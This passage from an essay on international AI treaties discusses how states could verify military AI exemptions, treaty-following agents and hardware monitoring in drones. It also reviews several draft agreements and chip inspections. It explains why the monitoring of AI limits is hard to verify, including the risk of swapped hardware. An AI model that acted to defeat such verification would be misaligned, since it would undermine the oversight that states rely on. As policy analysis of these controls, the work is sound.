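The third condition raises the problem of exempt chips again, because a state could run obedient agents in the data centres it declares and different ones elsewhere. On the fourth, Petrie and colleagues discuss installing their monitoring hardware in drones, so that a state could prove what limits it had programmed into them. They concede that it would be very hard to guarantee that the army couldn't swap the hardware out when a conflict began, which is when a rival would most want the limits to hold.

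Treaty-following agents could still help a government that wants to keep its word, because they might stop a careless commander or a faulty system from breaking a treaty by accident. But a rival that can't verify the agents has to judge the government's promise much as it would without them.

### Government projects in draft treaties

Proposals for international AI agreements treat a government's own projects in very different ways. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whether countries meet common standards for civilian AI. Countries could then refuse imports made with AI from countries that failed. The plan leaves out military AI, which avoids the most difficult inspections but does not reassure a state that fears another's army.

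At the opposite extreme, another 2023 proposal, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, would make a single international laboratory the only institution in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Member states would halt all other work of that kind, so a secret defence project would be as much a breach as a company's. But governments would have to give up far more than an exemption, and the proposal does not address how to persuade them.

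In November 2025, Scher and other researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, for civilian and military projects alike, and track chips to enforce the ban. Even a modest exemption would defeat the agreement, because the 50,000 exempt chips in the earlier example could exceed such a low limit in 14 hours.

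Draft rules on autonomous weapons apply directly to armies but would require much less checking. In 2023, the United States and several allies submitted draft articles to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that relied on each state to review its own weapons. Self-review exposes no secrets, but it leaves a rival almost nothing to verify.

A treaty could instead let armies keep exempt data centres under certain conditions. Each state would declare how many chips it had exempted, and inspectors would count the chips and check the connections between them without seeing any software. This would go further than the reporting rule for nuclear submarines. The drawback is that states would have to admit foreign inspectors to military data centres. The United States and Russia once allowed such inspectors at missile bases but no longer do.
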